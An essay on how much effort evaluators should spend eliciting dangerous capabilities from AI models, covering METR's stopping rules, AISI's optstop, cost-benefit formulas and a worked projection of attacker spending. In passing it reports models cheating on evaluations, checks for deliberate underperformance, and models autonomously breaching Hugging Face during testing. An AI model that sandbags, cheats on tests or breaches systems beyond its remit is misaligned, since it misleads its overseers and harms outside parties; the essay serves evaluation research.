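Under METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines, evaluators decide when to stop based on the model's failures. They start with the best available scaffold and some basic fine-tuning, then run the model on practice tasks and review what went wrong.

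The guidelines require evaluators to fix spurious failures but only to try to fix real ones. A third category, trade-offs, covers problems that are easy to fix on one kind of task but whose fix may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can either correct trade-offs wherever they appear, or find a fix on the practice tasks and accept whatever problems remain in the final test.

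Evaluators can stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the top five causes and found that new types keep emerging.

The "top five" rule sets a stopping point, but if new failures keep appearing, more work might still raise the score. An attacker with a year to work would go on to fix more than five causes. The count also depends on judgement. One evaluator might treat "misuses its tools" as a single cause, while another splits it into five and finishes much sooner.

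METR's remedy is to have evaluators explain every failed run in writing and have a third party check the transcripts to see whether the evaluators were entitled to leave that failure unfixed. Its guidelines list low scores on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation, and much better scores on the practice tasks than on the held-out ones as a sign of overfitting. If the evaluators' decisions to exclude or rerun certain attempts lowered the score significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. Evaluators also have to declare that they don't think another team could significantly improve on their result, and ideally another team then tries.

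METR's later work has put more effort into checking whether results are misleading. For METR's GPT-5 evaluation, described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and METR found many cases of cheating through it. These checks make a low score more believable, but an evaluator still needs a separate rule for setting the budget.

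Fixing failures by hand works best on small tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that people can clear obstacles such as CAPTCHAs and broken infrastructure in a handful of long, realistic tasks, but not in hundreds. Small tests also give a prompt optimizer the least to learn from, so METR's method is useful where automated search is weak.

### Stop when another rollout is worth less than it costs

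An economist would tell the evaluator to continue while

q × L > c + d,

where q is the chance that the next batch of work reveals a danger that would otherwise go unnoticed, L is the harm that the developer would then prevent, c is the cost of the batch and d is the cost of the delay. Suppose L is $100 million, a batch costs $10,000 and takes a day, and each day of delay costs $200,000. The batch is worth running if it has more than a 0.21% chance of finding the danger. If it caused no delay, a 0.01% chance would be enough. So at these stakes, time matters about twenty times as much as money, and an evaluator should be willing to pay a lot to run searches in parallel.

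The formula is correct but hard to use, because nobody knows q, an optimizer's progress can come in jumps, and estimates of L could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The developer also has a conflict of interest. It pays for the testing and the delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm, so it will stop too soon if it counts only its own losses.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, software for a narrower version of the problem. Optstop tracks the range of plausible scores for each task and for the whole test, and it stops running a task when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, including MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores, though AISI expects smaller reductions when evaluators planned fewer runs to begin with. If the estimated success rate is below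 1%, optstop collects more data before stopping, because finding a single rare success can be the purpose of a test. Pilditch writes in *Knowing When to Stop* that every task stays eligible for testing, and AISI says evaluators don't need to know the tasks' difficulty in advance, which suits new safety tests.

This software measures how precisely the evaluator knows the score for one set-up, but it can't detect whether a different prompt would do better. It can still free up money for the prompt search by letting the evaluator skip further runs on tasks whose results are already clear.

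### A combined procedure

The adversary's budget gives the spending level to aim for, AISI's method gives a minimum run length, and METR's guidelines help clean up the set-up before an expensive search. The evaluator can stop early if the curve really has flattened. An evaluator could combine these rules as follows.

1. **Write down the adversary and the threshold before testing.** Include the budget, whether the target resets, and whether the attacker can fine-tune. An evaluator who has already seen a score of 43% will be tempted to imagine a poorer attacker.
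2. **Reserve the held-out tasks and the money to run them.** Otherwise the search will use up both.
3. **Clean up the set-up on practice tasks.** Fix the spurious failures, then lengthen the runs until the model's reach stops growing.
4. **Pilot several optimizers with a small share of the budget,** and drop the ones that are clearly worse.
5. **Split the money between search and runs.** Put most of it into the search if the attacker gets one try, and more into long or repeated runs if the target resets.
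6. **Sweep the budget.** Save the best prompt at about a tenth, a third and all of the spending, and score each one on the held-out tasks.
7. **Project the curve to the adversary's budget,** then add margins for falling prices and new methods.
8. **Have a second team try to beat the result.** Give it the same money but not the first team's prompts.
9. **Set a date for the next test.**

If the model crosses the threshold at any point, the evaluator can stop and report it. The crossing has to be on held-out tasks, since the best score on the practice tasks is partly luck, and somebody should read the transcripts to make sure the model didn't cheat.

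A small pilot can only rule out the worst optimizers. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compared cheaper and more expensive agents on seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 comparisons between neighbouring agents on the trade-off between cost and accuracy, the benchmark was too small to establish that the more expensive agent was better. Keeping two optimizers of different types is safer than keeping only the pilot's winner.

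The pilot should also record what each run costs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33. An attacker will choose the cheaper scaffold unless one that costs 33 times as much per run is much more successful.

For the sweep, evaluators can save money by doing only the longest runs and calculating what the score would have been under lower limits. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this method because it compares the same model on the same completed runs. But METR points out that an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. Cutting off a long run may therefore understate what the agent could do if it knew about the shorter limit, which would make the curve look too steep. Evaluators can check for this with a few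 new runs at the lower limit.

### The invented case, worked through

Suppose the evaluator has 100 held-out tasks and each run costs $10. The first column of the table includes only what an attacker would have to spend to do the same thing against one target.

| Attacker's spending | Search | Attempts at the target | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,980 | 2 runs | 33% |
| About $6,300 | $6,240 | 6 runs | 38% |
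| $20,000 | $19,800 | 20 runs | 43% |

The evaluator pays more than $20,000 because it has 100 targets, compared with the attacker's one. The search costs $19,800 and produces the two earlier prompts at no extra cost. Scoring the three prompts takes 2,800 runs, which cost $28,000. The total is $47,800, excluding any pilot or second team.

The developer is worried about an attacker with $100,000, and it expects tokens to become three times cheaper within a year. The projected score is

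43 + 10 × log₁₀(100,000/20,000) + 10 × log₁₀(3) = 43 + 7.0 + 4.8 = 54.8%.

The expected fall in prices puts the projection above the 50% threshold, so the developer should not treat the measured 43% as a pass. At today's prices, the projection is 50.0%, exactly at the threshold.

The projection of 54.8% has a standard error of about 7 points if the 100 tasks are a random sample of those an attacker might face and every task solved on the small budget was also solved on the larger ones. The chance that the true figure is above 50% is then about 75%, provided the line stays straight. That proviso is a much bigger source of uncertainty than sampling error, because the evaluator observed a tenfold range of spending and is projecting to a budget fifteen times the largest one tested.

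### Which assumption decides?

The next table repeats the calculation with different slopes and attackers, including the threefold fall in prices each time.

| Points gained per tenfold | $10,000 attacker | $100,000 attacker | $1 million attacker | $10 million attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| 5 | 44% | 49% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 15 | 46% | 61% | 76% | 91% |

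If the curve is nearly flat, the model stays below the threshold whatever the attacker's budget. If the attacker has only $10,000, the slope hardly matters. Otherwise, the result depends on both. With a slope of 10, any attacker with more than about $33,000 gets past 50% within a year. Against an attacker with $100,000, the model stays below the threshold only if the slope is below about 6.

More testing can improve the estimate of the slope but can't reveal who the attacker is, so part of the effort should go into gathering evidence about real groups. The $10,000 column also assumes that the attacker can't start from a prompt shared by someone richer. Nobody should take the last column literally, since it projects 1,500 times beyond what the evaluator tested.

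The margin for new methods matters most in close cases. If the second team uses a different optimizer and reaches 46%, the evaluator should restart the projection from 46%, which raises the 49% in the second row to 52%. This result would also show that the first search was not close to the model's limit, so it would be reasonable to add a further margin for methods neither team tried, based on how far outsiders have beaten the developer's past scores.

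The price assumption matters little here only because it is modest. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold drop. That would add 40 points to the formula's projection and bring it to 90%. But next year's price for a capability partly reflects next year's models, which attackers may be able to use whether or not the developer releases this one. For a release decision, the relevant figure is the expected fall in the cost of running this particular model. Brown's figure is more useful for deciding how quickly defenders have to prepare. *Open-World Evaluations* similarly argues for measuring what agents can do under favourable conditions, since those abilities may soon be widespread.

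### Missed dangers and false alarms

A developer doesn't have to be certain that a model is dangerous before treating it that way. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, L the harm if the developer wrongly treats it as safe, and F the cost if the developer wrongly treats it as dangerous. Acting as though the model is dangerous is cheaper on average when

p > F/(F + L).

If a miss would cost $200 million and a false alarm $10 million, the developer should act if p is above about 5%. In the worked case p is about 75%, so the developer should act unless a false alarm would be more than three times as costly as a miss.

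Another $20,000 of prompt search is very unlikely to lower p from 75% to below 5% and change the decision, so the developer would do better to spend the money on safeguards. The same $20,000 would be far more valuable if p were 4% or 6%. Further search is most useful when the evidence leaves the decision close, and the score is often not close to the threshold in those cases.

False alarms do cause harm. Restrictions on a model's hacking abilities also affect the people who use it to find and fix flaws. Companies may dispute an expensive restriction, and *We need a science of evals* warns that current evaluations might not stand up in court. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to perform equally well. If that holds for hacking, an attacker who can't get the new model might sometimes get similar results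 from a smaller one at 25 times the price. On the curve in the example, a 25-fold difference in price corresponds to 14 points. Keeping the model away from attackers would therefore still make a considerable difference, though less to a state than to a small gang.

Delay is often the main drawback of a long search, and evaluators may not have time for one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers are getting far less time with models before release, while the price of computing power is rising. The same article reports that OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. A long search runs a model with hacking tools and few refusals thousands of times, so evaluators should also consider the risk of an accident when they set the budget.

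A developer has reason to stop measuring and assume the model has the capability in at least three situations: when the safeguards cost less than the search that might show they are unnecessary, when the score is still climbing at the highest budget the developer can afford and an attacker could spend hundreds of times more, and when there are too few realistic tasks to hold any back for testing. OpenAI's "High" label for GPT-5.4 Thinking was an assumption of this general kind.

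Assuming that a model has a dangerous capability, instead of testing for it, works only if the developer has safeguards to apply. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so for an open-weight release, the assumption means delaying or not publishing. The developer still needs to test at some point, because it has to know roughly how dangerous the model is to choose strong enough safeguards.

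### When to test again

A developer can also use a projection to decide when to retest. Suppose another model's projected score against its attacker is 47% at today's prices, again with a threshold of 50%. If the slope is 10 and prices fall threefold each year, the projection rises by 4.8 points a year and reaches the threshold in about seven and a half months. To allow for errors, the developer might retest after five months. With a slope of 5, the projection would take fifteen months to reach the threshold, although new methods would probably arrive well before then.

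Redwood Research recommends treating a changing situation as a series of fixed periods and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve. The evaluator should retest before the planned date if prices fall more than the developer assumed, a fine-tuning service launches, someone steals the weights, evidence emerges that an attacker has more money than expected, or a published optimizer beats the old ones. To check for a better optimizer, the evaluator can run each promising new method on the same small set of practice tasks and order a full retest if it beats the old best score by more than the margin.

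Retests should need a smaller budget than the original test, because the evaluator can start from the best prompts already found and spend the search budget on new methods. For a new model, though, the evaluator has to find the minimum informative budget again before relying on any of the old curves.
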